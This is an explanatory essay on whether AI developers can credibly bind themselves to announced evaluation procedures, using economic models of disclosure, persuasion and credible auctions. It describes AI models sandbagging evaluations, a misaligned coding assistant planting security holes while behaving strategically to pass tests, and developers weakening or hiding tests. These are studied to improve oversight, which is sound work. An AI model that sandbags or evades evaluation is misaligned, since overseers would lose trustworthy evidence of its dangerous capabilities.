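# Can an AI Developer Bind Itself to an Announced Evaluation Procedure When Only It Sees the Results?

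## What an announced evaluation procedure promises, and what outsiders can see

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. Several publish an evaluation procedure in advance, stating which tests they will run and what they will do if the results are bad. Most of those who rely on these announcements are outsiders, such as regulators, business customers, and competitors deciding whether they can be careful too without losing ground. They don't see the testing, so they have to judge how far to trust the announcement and what the developer later tells them. Economists studied this problem long before AI, using salesmen, prosecutors and company managers as examples, and their models give fairly exact conditions under which an announcement is credible.

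Larkfield, an invented developer, announces a test before releasing a new model. Two groups of novices, one with the model's help and one without, will attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hard steps in making a biological weapon. If the helped group does clearly better, Larkfield will hold the model back until the model has safeguards that a team of hired attackers cannot get past.

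The example is an if-then commitment, a pattern Holden Karnofsky described in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and it delays release or even development until it does. Karnofsky's example of X is the ability to advise someone with about $50,000, six months and no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Real developers have published policies of roughly this form since late 2023.

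### Four promises in one announcement

Larkfield has promised four things, and outsiders have a different view of each.

An announced procedure promises that the developer will run the test. The ideal test would require novices to make and release a real weapon, so nobody can run it, and every actual test is a stand-in. These stand-ins vary widely in cost. Karnofsky's list runs from laboratory work with non-dangerous substitutes, which is slow and expensive, to simple question-and-answer tests in chemistry and biology, which were the most common kind when he wrote. A company that announced the laboratory study but fell behind schedule and ran the question-and-answer test instead would save a good deal of money. Outsiders usually see only a paragraph in the document that accompanies the release, so they have no independent evidence of whether a test took place.

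The developer promises to run the test with full elicitation, meaning a serious effort to get the model to show everything it can do. A model that seems to lack an ability may show it under different prompts, after different fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) or with more tools. Karnofsky proposes giving this work to experienced researchers with enough time and resources. But an outsider can't tell from a score of twenty percent whether two people worked on elicitation for a week or a strong team worked on it for three months. The score may also be low because the model recognised the test and underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) discusses this at length. Volkswagen did something similar when it installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests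 and switched to a cleaner mode during them.

Larkfield promises to report the result. Outsiders see the report but not what Larkfield left out of it, such as a second test that went badly or three earlier runs of the same test. Reporting some true results while withholding others is called selective disclosure, and a developer can do it without lying.

The developer's promise to act on the result is the most visible of the four, because a release is public. If Larkfield published a bad result and released the model anyway, anybody could object. But a release after a reported pass looks proper regardless of how the developer obtained the pass, and outsiders can't see some of the actions the developer promises to take. Karnofsky's example also covers how the developer stores the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), and customers can't inspect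 that.

So Larkfield can break any of the first three promises and still appear to keep the fourth. Economists who study auctions call such a breach a safe deviation, meaning that what each observer sees could also have happened if the rules had been followed.

Larkfield therefore knows what the model can do and what its staff did while testing it, and outsiders know neither. The test is meant to inform outsiders about the model, but because Larkfield does the testing itself, they can't see how it was done, and that can undo most of what the test was for. A calculation by Kovařík and colleagues illustrates this. A company checks a coding assistant that it thinks has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. A misaligned assistant would plant a security hole in 1 percent of its answers. The company runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant only if it finds no hole. A misaligned assistant would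 pass with probability 0.99 to the power 1,000, so the odds that an assistant with a clean record is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000.

Kovařík and colleagues call this safety case naive because an assistant that reasons strategically would not misbehave at a fixed rate. An outsider also has reason to doubt the figure because it depends on the company having run 1,000 tests. If the company had run only 100, the chance of misalignment after a clean record would be about 27 percent. The chance would also be about 27 percent if the company had run all 1,000 but its checks caught only one security hole in ten. In all three cases, the company can truthfully write that its tests found no security holes.

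### What a binding promise is worth

Commitment is the ability to fix one's later conduct in advance, so that going back on it is impossible or would leave one worse off. A small trust game, with payoffs in arbitrary units, quantifies this. An outsider first decides whether to rely on Larkfield's model. If the outsider does, Larkfield either follows the announced procedure or cuts corners.

| What happens | Outsider gets | Larkfield gets |
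|---|---|---|
| The outsider stays away | 0 | 0 |
| The outsider relies on the model, Larkfield cuts corners | −100 | 25 |
| The outsider relies on the model, Larkfield keeps to the procedure | 50 | 10 |

Once the outsider relies on the model, Larkfield earns 25 by cutting corners and 10 by keeping its word. The outsider can work this out, so it stays away and both get nothing, although both would prefer the outcome in the bottom row. Larkfield could change this by attaching a penalty to its promise, such as a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the procedure. Cutting corners brings in 15 extra, so a penalty of 15 is enough to remove the temptation. The outsider then relies on the model, and Larkfield keeps its word and never pays the penalty. It earns 10 instead of nothing, which is why a developer might want to bind itself.

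All this assumes that somebody notices the breach. If outsiders catch one breach in ten, the penalty has to be 150 to have the same effect, and if they catch none, no penalty is large enough. So an announced procedure is credible when the developer gains nothing from any departure that would go undetected.

Could the outsider simply check for itself? Suppose an inspection costs it 30 and always reveals whether Larkfield cut corners. If the outsider inspected every time, Larkfield would always comply. But then the outsider would be paying 30 to learn what it already knew, and it would be tempted to skip the inspection. Without promises, the best the two can settle into is a mixture in which the outsider inspects 60 percent of the time and Larkfield cuts corners 30 percent of the time. The outsider's average payoff is 5. An outsider that could bind itself to inspect every time would get 20.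 (If inspection costs only 10, the figures are 35 and 40, so the damage depends a lot on how expensive checking is.)

This is the argument that evaluation is much less useful without a commitment to run it, do it properly and act on what it finds, which are three of Larkfield's four promises. An inspector who might skip the inspection, skimp on it or ignore the result gives Larkfield little reason to behave well. The fourth promise, to report the results, isn't needed in the inspection game because the inspector is the one who needs to know them. But Larkfield inspects itself, so it has to keep all four promises.

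### Three benchmarks: talk, evidence and a binding test

The economic literature has three standard models of how much a receiver (here, outsiders) can learn from a sender (the developer) it cannot watch. Frechette (2017), in slides on a laboratory experiment about communication, sorts them by whether the receiver can verify the sender's messages and whether the sender can commit to a rule for sending them. Cheap talk has neither, disclosure has only verification, and Bayesian persuasion has full commitment.

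One example can illustrate all three. A regulator initially believes that Larkfield's model is safe with probability 0.3. This probability is its prior, and the updated probability after it hears from Larkfield is its posterior. The regulator considers approving an unsafe model as bad as rejecting a safe one, so it approves if its posterior is at least 0.5. Larkfield wants approval whether or not the model is safe.

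In **cheap talk**, Larkfield knows whether the model is safe and simply tells the regulator. If saying "safe" were enough to win approval, Larkfield would say it every time, so the word carries no information. The regulator's posterior stays at 0.3, and it always refuses approval. Cheap talk can still be informative when the parties' interests are close enough. If liability law made Larkfield lose 1 from the approval of an unsafe model instead of gaining 1, Larkfield would admit when the model was unsafe, and the regulator could believe it.

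Under **verifiable disclosure**, Larkfield may now stay silent but cannot forge evidence. The classic argument comes from two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and the other Milgrom's *Good news and bad news*, in which buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Suppose that safety scores run from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and that outsiders value a model at its expected score. At first they would assume a silent developer has the average score of 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 publish. Outsiders then infer that a silent developer has a 1, a 2 or a 3, with an average of 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. Then the developer with a 2 does the same. Only a developer with a 1 stays silent, so everyone can infer its score. Economists call this unravelling. In the regulator's case, Larkfield proves safety when it can, and the regulator correctly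 treats silence as an admission that it cannot.

If this argument always worked, nobody would need to regulate reporting. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One reason is that shareholders cannot tell whether the manager has any information to release. The same doubt arises in the scoring example if half of all developers, at random, have no result. A silent developer may then have nothing to report, so the argument stops early. Developers that scored 1 or 2 stay silent along with those that have no result, and outsiders value every silent developer at about 2.6, which benefits a developer with a 1 the most.

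An AI company that publishes no test results on biological weapons may have disliked its result, or it may never have run a test. Announcing a procedure should rule out the second, more innocent explanation, because everyone then knows that a result should exist. But this works only if outsiders can tell that the company ran the test. Running it is the first of Larkfield's promises and one of the hardest for outsiders to observe.

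**Bayesian persuasion.** In this model, the sender publicly chooses a test, always runs it and reports the outcome truthfully, so its only freedom is in designing the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) introduced the model with the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The numbers in that example apply unchanged to Larkfield.

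A perfectly accurate test would win approval for 30 models in 100. Larkfield can do better with a test that passes every safe model and also lets through a share *q* of the unsafe ones. After a pass, the probability that the model is safe is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

Larkfield wants *q* as large as possible while this stays at 0.5 or above, which gives *q* = 3/7. Out of 100 models, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. The regulator is just willing to approve after a pass, so it approves 60 models, although it knows that only 30 of them are safe and that Larkfield designed the test to get approvals. The regulator has not made a mistake, and its beliefs average out to the prior, as they must (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). More generally, for any prior below 0.5, Larkfield's best test wins approval with twice the prior probability.

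That 60 percent is the commitment payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender can't get more by communicating in any way that involves less commitment, so this payoff is an upper limit against which to measure weaker arrangements. Forty models fail, and Larkfield is tempted to relabel each of them as a pass. If the regulator expected this, it would learn nothing from a pass and would approve no models.

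| Per 100 models | Approved | Regulator decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 70 |
| Verifiable disclosure by a developer known to have the evidence | 30 | 100 |
| Bayesian persuasion with Larkfield's best test | 60 | 70 |

In the right-hand column, the test that is best for Larkfield leaves the regulator correct 70 times in 100, as often as if it had ignored Larkfield and refused everybody. The whole gain from commitment goes to the developer. A fully credible procedure can therefore be of almost no use to outsiders if the developer also picks the test, and whether a company will keep to its procedure is a separate question from whether the procedure is any good.

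Commitment can also be partial. In the experiment that Frechette describes, the sender announces a rule, learns the truth and may then secretly revise the rule. The message follows the announced rule with probability ρ and the revised one otherwise. Larkfield will report a pass whenever the revision counts, so unsafe models pass at least 1 − ρ of the time, and the regulator can tolerate a rate of at most 3/7. If ρ is 4/7 or higher, Larkfield can offset the effect of revisions by announcing a stricter test, and it still gets its 60 approvals. Below 4/7, even a flawless announced test lets too many unsafe models pass, so in this example approvals drop abruptly from 60 to zero.

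### The three assumptions inside "commitment"

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, point out that "commitment" combines three assumptions: the receiver knows exactly which test the sender ran, the sender discloses all the results, and the sender cannot fake or misreport them.

Larkfield's promises to run the test and to elicit fully both correspond to the public choice of test, because running a test half-heartedly amounts to running a different, weaker one. Its promise to report corresponds to disclosure and the ban on faking. Its last promise, to act on the result, has no counterpart in these models, because in them the receiver acts. Larkfield decides on its own releases, so the trust game and its penalty are a better guide to that promise.

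The three assumptions do not matter equally. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the choice of test is public and the sender cannot fake results, the sender may hide whatever it likes and the outcome is the same as under full commitment. Kamenica (2019) repeats this result in a survey. This is unravelling again, since the regulator knows which test Larkfield ran and treats silence as bad news. Making the testing visible would thus achieve much of what a rule about honest reporting would. Arieli and Stewart drop both public choice and full disclosure, and show that the sender can still reach the commitment payoff, provided that it can always run at least one test and the receiver has a sufficiently unwelcome response available. If Larkfield can also fake results, it is back to cheap talk and gets no approvals.

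In some places the assumptions are close to true. American prosecutors have had a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), and they disclose incriminating evidence without being forced to. A soft-drink maker that runs a public taste test chooses the test, and its customers see the result. The assumptions don't hold for a developer testing its own model on its own computers unless a law, a contract or some technical device makes them hold. The original theoretical model also requires that the sender know no more than the receiver when it picks the test. Larkfield doesn't meet this condition, because it trained the AI model and probably has a good idea of how the test will come out.

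When only the auctioneer sees the bids, or only the rater sees the grading, at least one of the three assumptions does not hold. Trial registers, cryptographic proofs and outside evaluators placed inside the company are attempts to restore one of them.

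## Auctions run by a seller who alone sees the bids

An auction house that takes bids by telephone announces the rules, runs the sale, and then tells each bidder separately what happened. Larkfield is in much the same position. Auction theory usually assumes that the seller follows the announced rules. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) dropped that assumption and asked which auctions a seller would run honestly even if she could cheat without any single bidder detecting it.

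They had real cases in mind. A Connecticut auctioneer admitted that when an elderly customer who trusted him mailed in bids, he charged the customer the full amount, even where the runner-up had bid considerably less. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out invented bids, known as chandelier bids, to give an impression of demand. The trade publication Digiday reported in 2017 that some online advertising intermediaries were raising their minimum prices after the bids came in.

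### Innocent explanations

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders like this format because they can bid what the item is worth to them, since a bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays if she does.

Suppose Ruth bids 100 and Piet bids 60 in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ruth should pay 60, but the seller, who alone has seen both bids, charges her 99 and gains 39. Ruth cannot tell that she was overcharged, because she would also have paid 99 in an honest auction if Piet had bid 99. Piet knows only that he lost and paid nothing, as the rules prescribe.

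Akbarpour and Li call the imaginary bid of 99 an innocent explanation. To define this term for any auction, they imagine a seller who telephones the bidders one at a time. On each call she gives the bidder a message and a list of acceptable replies, and hears his reply. She then makes another call or ends the auction by choosing a winner and the payments. Each bidder observes only his own calls, whether he won and what he paid.

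Write *R* for the announced rules and *D* for what the seller does instead. Let *v* be the list of all the bidders' values (what the item is worth to each of them), and let *oᵢ*(*D*, *v*) be everything bidder *i* observes when the seller does *D*. The bidders themselves play as the rules intend. Then *D* is a safe deviation if, for every bidder *i* and every possible *v*, there are some values *w* for the other bidders such that

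*oᵢ*(*D*, *v*) = *oᵢ*(*R*, (*vᵢ*, *w*)).

For Ruth, the left-hand side is "bid 100, won, paid 99" when Piet's value is 60. The right-hand side is the same if *w* is 99. The rules are credible if no safe deviation earns the seller more on average than following them:

E[*u*(*R*, *v*)] ≥ E[*u*(*D*, *v*)] for every safe *D*,

where *u* is the seller's revenue and the average runs over the values that the bidders might have.

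The definition lets the seller give different bidders contradictory explanations. Consider a middleman who passes an owner's asking price to a buyer and earns a 10 percent commission. If the owner asks for 100, the middleman can quote 130 and keep the extra 30 if the buyer accepts. The buyer believes the owner asked for 130 and the owner believes the buyer accepted 100, so they would discover the deception if they talked to each other about the price.

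In another respect, the definition is lenient towards the seller. A safe deviation must have an innocent explanation for every possible list of values, so the seller in this model never takes even a small risk of exposure. Real sellers might, so a credible auction can still tempt one who is willing to risk getting caught.

### Paying one's own bid

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. If Ruth bids 50 and wins, she knows that she owes 50, whatever anybody else did. The seller could keep the item or sell it to a lower bidder without Ruth or the lower bidder noticing, but either choice would bring in less money, so the seller has no profitable safe deviation.

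Akbarpour and Li prove that in every credible sealed-bid auction, what a winner pays depends only on the winner's own bid. The drawback is that bidders have to guess what their rivals will bid. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and no minimum price, each should bid half of what the item is worth to them. A bidder who misjudges the competition will overpay or lose an item she could have had at a good price.

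The protection also depends on the seller being unable to set a new price after reading the bids. *Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers a digital platform that can do so. If everybody bids half their value, Ruth's bid of 50 reveals that the item is worth 100 to her. The platform can then offer it to her at just under 100, and she will still accept.

In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, Dianat and Freer (2021) tested whether sellers would exploit a second-price auction, using subjects at the University of East Anglia. Two bidders received random values between 0 and 100, and a third subject played the seller and kept the revenue. The instructions to all subjects gave the second-price rule but also allowed the seller to charge the winner anything up to the winning bid. The groups changed anonymously in each of the ten rounds, so no seller could build a reputation.

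Of the 48 sellers, 3 never overcharged, 22 sometimes did and 23 always did. On average, sellers took 60 percent of the gap between the two bids. In a separate task, where subjects could earn more by misreporting a number, 43 of the same 48 told the truth. So at least 40 people told the truth in that task but overcharged somebody in the auction.

Bidders partly anticipated this. They bid about 83 percent of their values, compared with 101 percent when the second-price rule applied automatically and 74 percent in a first-price auction. In theory, bidders who expected the maximum overcharge would have bid as in a first-price auction, and the seller would have earned an average of 33 under either format. In the laboratory, sellers earned 53 when they were free to cheat and 36 when they were not.

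Most sellers still took less than they could have. Dianat and Freer suspected that people dislike breaking a rule, so they ran the game again without mentioning a rule. Sellers then took 27 percentage points more of the gap between the bids. This is some evidence that an announcement restrains people even when nobody can detect a breach. But the sellers were playing for about £20 each, and the likelihood of overcharging rose by four percentage points for every 10 tokens added to the gap. A company with a valuable product waiting for release faces a much stronger temptation.

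### Raising the price by telephone

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and that bidder pays the price at which the last rival quit. Akbarpour and Li show that this can work even when the seller speaks to each bidder privately and could invent as many rivals as she likes.

Ruth and Piet again value the item at 100 and 60. The item is worth nothing to the seller, who believes that each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. She has announced a reserve price, the lowest price she will accept, of 50. Piet quits when the price reaches 60. If the seller stops there, she earns 60. She could instead tell Ruth that somebody has bid more, but she knows only that Ruth's value is between 60 and 100.

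If the seller pushes the price to 70, Ruth will stay with probability 30/40, or 75 percent. If Ruth quits, the seller is left with the item, because under the rules a bidder who has quit can no longer win. The seller's expected revenue is therefore 0.75 × 70 = 52.5, which is less than the 60 she already has. Pushing the price to 80 would give 0.5 × 80 = 40. Ruth would have paid either price, but the seller can't know that.

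Fake bids are unprofitable only if the announced reserve price is already the best one for the seller, which is 50 in this example. Suppose the seller had announced no reserve and Piet had quit at 20. Ruth's value would then lie between 20 and 100, and she would stay until 50 with probability 50/80. Inventing bids up to 50 would raise the seller's expected revenue from 20 to 31.25.

Akbarpour and Li turn this into a general proof. Under any safe deviation by the seller, each bidder still does best by staying in until the price reaches his value. If some safe deviation raised the seller's average revenue, she could have announced it as her auction and earned the same. But the auction she announced already earns the most that any auction can, so no safe deviation can raise her average revenue.

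This result depends on the seller not knowing Ruth's value. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) studies a version in which the questions start at the highest value and work down. Three bidders have values of 100, 10 and 1. The seller asks each whether the item is worth at least 100, then at least 99, and so on, until two of them have said yes. She stops at 10, which is the correct price, and never learns that the third bidder's value was 1. This protects the third bidder, who may not want the seller to know that value in a later negotiation. But before the seller finds the correct price, she learns that the winner would pay 100, so she can charge him 100 and let him believe that a rival matched him.

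Nakamura and Okamoto prove that this conflict is unavoidable in second-price auctions with at least three bidders and three possible values, if the seller communicates privately and doesn't randomise. Any procedure that hides from the seller how far the losing values fell below the price gives her a safe way to overcharge. In the descending version, with three bidders whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average overcharge is close to 25. One remedy is to send all bidders the same final announcement of the price and who set it, but this reveals that bidder's value to everyone.

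To make a procedure more trustworthy, it helps to withhold from its operator whatever she would need to profit from a false report, at least until the outcome is fixed. Withholding other information doesn't always help.

### The trilemma

Akbarpour and Li combine these results into what they call an auction trilemma. It concerns optimal auctions, those that earn the seller the highest expected revenue that is possible when bidders act in their own interest and may stay away. No optimal auction in which only the winner pays has all three of the following properties:

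- It is static, meaning that each bidder acts once without knowing what the others have done.
- It is strategy-proof, meaning that a bidder's best strategy is the same whatever the others do.
- It is credible.

Each standard format has two of them.

| Optimal auction, with the best reserve price | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
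| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The theorem assumes symmetric independent private values, meaning that each bidder knows what the item is worth to him, his value carries no information about anybody else's, and all values come from the same distribution. The distribution must also be regular, a technical condition that the even spread from 0 to 100 satisfies. Under these assumptions, and a few further technical ones for the ascending auction, exactly one format has any given pair of the properties.

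The conflict arises because Ruth's price has to depend on the others' bids if she is to bid her true value whatever they do. If all the bids arrive in sealed envelopes, the seller knows every one of them before naming that price. The seller then has complete information, and Ruth's payment depends on facts that Ruth can't see. Any procedure with both features gives its operator an incentive to misreport. A first-price auction removes the dependence on hidden facts, and an ascending auction keeps the seller from learning how high every bidder would go before the price is set. In every credible auction, a bidder who could win without hearing from the seller again already knows what he would pay.

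The same problem appears outside the sale of single items. In *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026) prove a similar trilemma for markets in shared computing and network capacity. They also calculate how much an operator could gain in some example markets. Inventing customers raised the operator's revenue by between 0.9 and 2.2 percent of the total value the market created, and another safe deviation raised it by less than 0.02 percent. Proving that a safe deviation exists therefore doesn't show whether the gain is large enough to make it worthwhile.

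The economist William Vickrey suggested in 1961 that a neutral third party could run the auction. Akbarpour and Li reply that auction houses take a share of the sale price, which gives them a reason to inflate it, and that someone with no share has little reason to work hard. Lovén and colleagues find that separating the operator from the revenue restores credibility in the markets they study, under several further conditions, but that any ownership stake brings back the temptation to cheat. Sellers can also use cryptography to prove that they followed the rules, so the trilemma no longer applies to them.

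Reputation is a limited remedy for safe deviations, because bidders can't detect them at the time. Advertisers who take part in huge numbers of auctions can look for suspicious patterns in the prices they pay. Bidders have no such record when a government auctions radio spectrum only once in many years. AI releases are closer to the spectrum case, since a developer makes few of them and each involves a different model.

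### What Larkfield's outsiders can compare

In an evaluation, Larkfield is like the seller and the outsiders are like the bidders. Each outsider sees a different part of what happened. Suppose a regulator receives a confidential summary of the biology test. A business customer reads the published paragraph and sees how the model behaves in its own work. A contractor hired to attack the safeguards knows which attacks it tried on the version of the model it received. A rival developer sees the score and the release date.

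A good score has an innocent explanation if some possible model, honestly put through the announced procedure, could have produced the same report. Suppose novices completed 21 percent of the laboratory tasks with the model's help and 20 percent without it. A harmless model tested with full effort could produce those figures. Weak elicitation and repeating the study until the figures looked good are therefore both safe deviations, because the resulting report would still have an innocent explanation.

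Specific details in the announcement can make some deviations detectable. If Larkfield had promised an eight-week study of the finished model but released the model three weeks after finishing it, outsiders could tell from the dates that it had not kept its promise. Vague wording makes deviations harder to detect. Akbarpour and Li note that what bidders observe has more innocent explanations when an auction's rules leave some choices to chance than when they fix every step. Similarly, a promise to run "appropriate tests" is compatible with almost any report.

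Outsiders can also share what they observed. Akbarpour and Li analyse groups of bidders who share everything they saw, so that a single explanation has to fit all of it. Suppose Larkfield tells the regulator that contractors attacked the final model for six weeks. A contractor that had an earlier version for two weeks assumes that another firm did the rest. Both accounts are plausible until the regulator telephones the contractors. Sharing information in this way never gives the operator more room to cheat, and it can leave less.

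In a second-price auction, however, it works only if every bidder takes part. If a third bidder bid 30 and won't talk to the others, Ruth and Piet can establish that they bid 100 and 60, but the seller can still claim that the third bid was 99.

The comparison with auctions starts to fail here because the developer holds the private information in an evaluation, whereas the bidders hold it in an auction. The seller knows only what the bidders tell her, so if they all pool what they know, she can no longer make anything up. Larkfield's outsiders could all meet and share every document and still not know how many times the study had been run. Larkfield's own testing staff know the number but, like a bidder who won't talk to the others, don't share it.

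The first-price auction's remedy partly applies here. A contract could promise a customer a refund whenever the customer's own records show the model doing something on an agreed list. The payment would depend on facts the customer can see, so Larkfield would have nothing to misstate. But this covers only harms that appear in a customer's records. The biology test concerns a weapon that a stranger might build, and its purpose is to detect that danger before anyone observes it.

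The ascending auction's remedy carries over less well to AI evaluations. A seller who invents a bid risks losing a sale because the fake bid can drive a real bidder away, whereas a falsely reassuring safety score gives customers a reason to stay. The seller also keeps to her rules because she doesn't know how high Ruth would go, but Larkfield trained the model and can try it out in private before the official test. A seller's private knowledge causes trouble even in auctions. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible if only the seller knows what the item costs her.

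## Designers who know more than their audience before the test is chosen

Akbarpour and Li's proof that the first-price auction is credible assumes that everybody knows the seller's cost, meaning what the item is worth to her if she keeps it. Anyone who knows this can work out which reserve price she should set. When a house is auctioned, though, usually only the owner knows this figure. Banchio and colleagues use a small example to show how a seller can exploit this advantage. Economists call such a seller an informed designer because she has relevant information when she chooses the procedure. Larkfield is also an informed designer, because it trained its own model.

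### A seller who alone knows her cost

Suppose Ruth and Piet each value an item at 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. If the cost is 0.7, the seller's best reserve price is 2. She then sells three times in four, for an average profit of 0.975, compared with 0.8 for a reserve of 1. If the cost is 0, she sets a reserve of 1 and accepts bids of 1 or 5/3. A bidder with a value of 2 will offer at most 5/3 when the alternative is to bid 1, because both bids then gain 1/4 on average. Bidding 5/3 wins three times in four, with ties settled by lot, and gains 1/3 per win, while bidding 1 wins one time in four and gains 1 per win.

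The seller telephones the bidders separately. Her cost is 0, so she tells Ruth that the reserve is 1, and Ruth bids 5/3. If the seller keeps to the rules, she will earn 5/3 whatever Piet does, because he won't bid more than that. Instead, she tells Piet that the reserve is 2, as it would be if her cost were 0.7. Half the time Piet's value is 1 and he declines, so she sells to Ruth for 5/3. The other half of the time he pays 2. Her average revenue is

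½ × 5/3 + ½ × 2 = 11/6,

or about 1.83 instead of 1.67. Neither bidder can detect this. If Ruth loses, she supposes that Piet also bid 5/3 and won the draw. Piet supposes that he has met a seller with a high cost. When everybody knew the seller's cost, she could only invent facts about other bidders, but now she can also invent facts about herself.

The bidders can work this out in advance. If Ruth expects the trick, she knows that a bid of 5/3 will lose whenever Piet's value is 2, so it wins half the time instead of three times in four. Her expected gain from that bid falls to 1/6, so she does better by bidding 1. Banchio and colleagues conclude that the seller eventually earns less profit because she cannot bind herself.

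In this small example, the seller could announce a reserve of 2 whatever her cost and lose nothing, because with a cost of 0 she earns 1.5 on average from either reserve. That works only because the example has so few possible values. Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the cost is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. A seller who could bind herself would set a reserve of 0.5 or 0.75, depending on her cost, and earn about 0.266 on average. One who fixes the reserve at 0.625 whatever her cost earns 0.246. A better fixed rule allows bids of exactly 0.5 or of 0.625 and above, and lets the high-cost seller refuse a bid of 0.5. It earns 0.263. So the loss is small, about 7 percent with the simple rule and 1 percent with the better one.

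These fixed rules illustrate a general result. Among sealed-bid auctions that treat bidders alike and charge only the winner, the credible ones give every bidder the same list of permitted bids, and that list doesn't depend on the seller's cost. Her cost matters only at the end, when she may refuse to sell below it. When costs and values vary continuously, no credible auction of this kind earns as much as the seller could if she were bound to her announced rules, so no static auction is both optimal and credible. In the optimal first-price auction, the seller almost always has a profitable way to cheat, whatever the early bids are.

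If the early bids are good, she raises the reserve for the last bidder, as she did with Piet. If they are bad, she lowers it. Suppose her cost is 0.7, there are three bidders with values of 1 or 2, and the first two have declined at the reserve of 2. Keeping the reserve at 2 for the third would earn her 0.65 on average. If she pretends to have a cost of 0 and quotes a reserve of 1, the third bidder, who doesn't know that the others have dropped out, will offer about 1.86 if his value is 2 and 1 if it is 1. Her average profit rises to about 0.73. Lowering the reserve this way also works in a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, so the optimal Dutch auction isn't credible either.

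The ascending (English) auction remains credible. Ruth stays in until the price reaches her value, whatever she believes about the seller's cost, so lying about the cost doesn't change how anybody bids. The seller can also return to Ruth after speaking to Piet, so letting the two compete is better for the seller than quoting Piet a high reserve and hoping he accepts.

### What a public announcement fixes

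The seller can solve this most simply by announcing the reserve price publicly before she contacts anybody. She can then no longer quote 1 to Ruth and 2 to Piet, so the optimal first-price auction becomes credible again. A public deadline can also restore credibility. If everyone knows that the seller accepts bids only at noon on Sunday, she can tell each bidder the reserve privately beforehand, because by the time she sees any bids, it is too late to change the reserve.

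Some sellers won't want to make the announcement, because they may prefer to keep the sale itself secret or may not know in advance when the item will be available. A seller can also get round the announcement. Banchio and colleagues return to the example with two bidders and let the seller, whose cost is 0, approach Ruth before announcing anything. The seller offers Ruth a choice between bidding 1 and bidding 1.48. If Ruth chooses 1.48, the seller will publicly announce a reserve of 2 and, if Piet doesn't meet it, secretly sell to Ruth for 1.48.

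If Ruth's value is 2, she gets the item half the time and gains 0.52 when she does, an average of 0.26, compared with at most 0.25 in the honest auction. The seller earns 1.74 on average instead of 1.67. Piet is worse off, but he sees a properly announced reserve. Ruth knows about the deal, so it isn't a safe deviation, but she has no reason to report it. The English auction withstands deals of this kind too.

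An AI developer that publishes its test plan likewise tells everyone the same thing at the same time. But Larkfield and the contractor it hires to attack its safeguards could have agreed beforehand which attacks the plan would leave out. Larkfield would get an easier test, and the contractor would get the work. The regulator would see a published plan that both followed exactly.

### Hiding private information inside the rules

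*Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) describes a dilemma for a principal (the person who sets the rules) who knows something the others don't. To conceal this information, he must choose the same rules whatever it is, but it may affect which rules he prefers.

Under Myerson's inscrutability principle, a principal who is bound by the rules never has to reveal private information by choosing them, because the rules themselves can depend on that information. Suppose that a low-cost seller would announce a reserve of 1 and a high-cost seller a reserve of 2, so that bidders could infer the cost from the announcement. Both sellers could instead announce, "The reserve will be 1 if my cost is 0, and 2 if it is 0.7." Bidders learn nothing from this announcement because both sellers make it. The sales and prices can still be what they would have been, because the seller's actual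 cost is used later, when the reserve is set.

A fully bound seller then loses nothing by privately knowing her cost. Mylovanov and Tröger prove a general version of this result in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, a later paper with the same main title as Myerson's. An informed principal can still get the contract she would have chosen before learning anything, provided that the parties can pay each other and that what each side knows affects only its own payoff and is independent of what the others know.

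The harm arises because the seller gains a reason to lie about her cost once she has heard a bid. Before she has spoken to anybody, she has no such reason, because the reserve that suits her true cost is the best one for her. After Ruth bids 5/3, selling to Piet means giving up 5/3 from Ruth, so the seller would like to act as though her cost had risen. Unless she is bound to the cost she started with, she can state a new one to Piet. The rule that kept her cost hidden now helps her do this, because only she can check one of its steps.

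Safety procedures often contain steps that depend on something only the developer knows. If Larkfield promises to choose tests suited to the abilities it expects the model to have, nobody else can see what it expects. Larkfield can run a few quick trials, find that the model does worryingly well at one kind of task, and then claim it had expected that kind of task to be unimportant. If the procedure prescribes the same tests for every model, Larkfield can't change them by revising its expectations, but the tests will fit some models badly.

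The result about bound principals also requires that the audience not care directly about what the principal knows. That holds in an auction, where bidders care about the seller's cost only because it affects the price. It fails here because Larkfield may know that the model is dangerous, which matters directly to outsiders.

### Choosing a test after learning the answer

In standard Bayesian persuasion, the sender chooses a test before it knows anything the receiver doesn't, so the choice itself carries no information. In *Interim Bayesian Persuasion* (Perez-Richet, 2014), the sender learns the truth first and then picks a test. The receiver sees the test and its true result, and can therefore also consider what kind of sender would have chosen that test.

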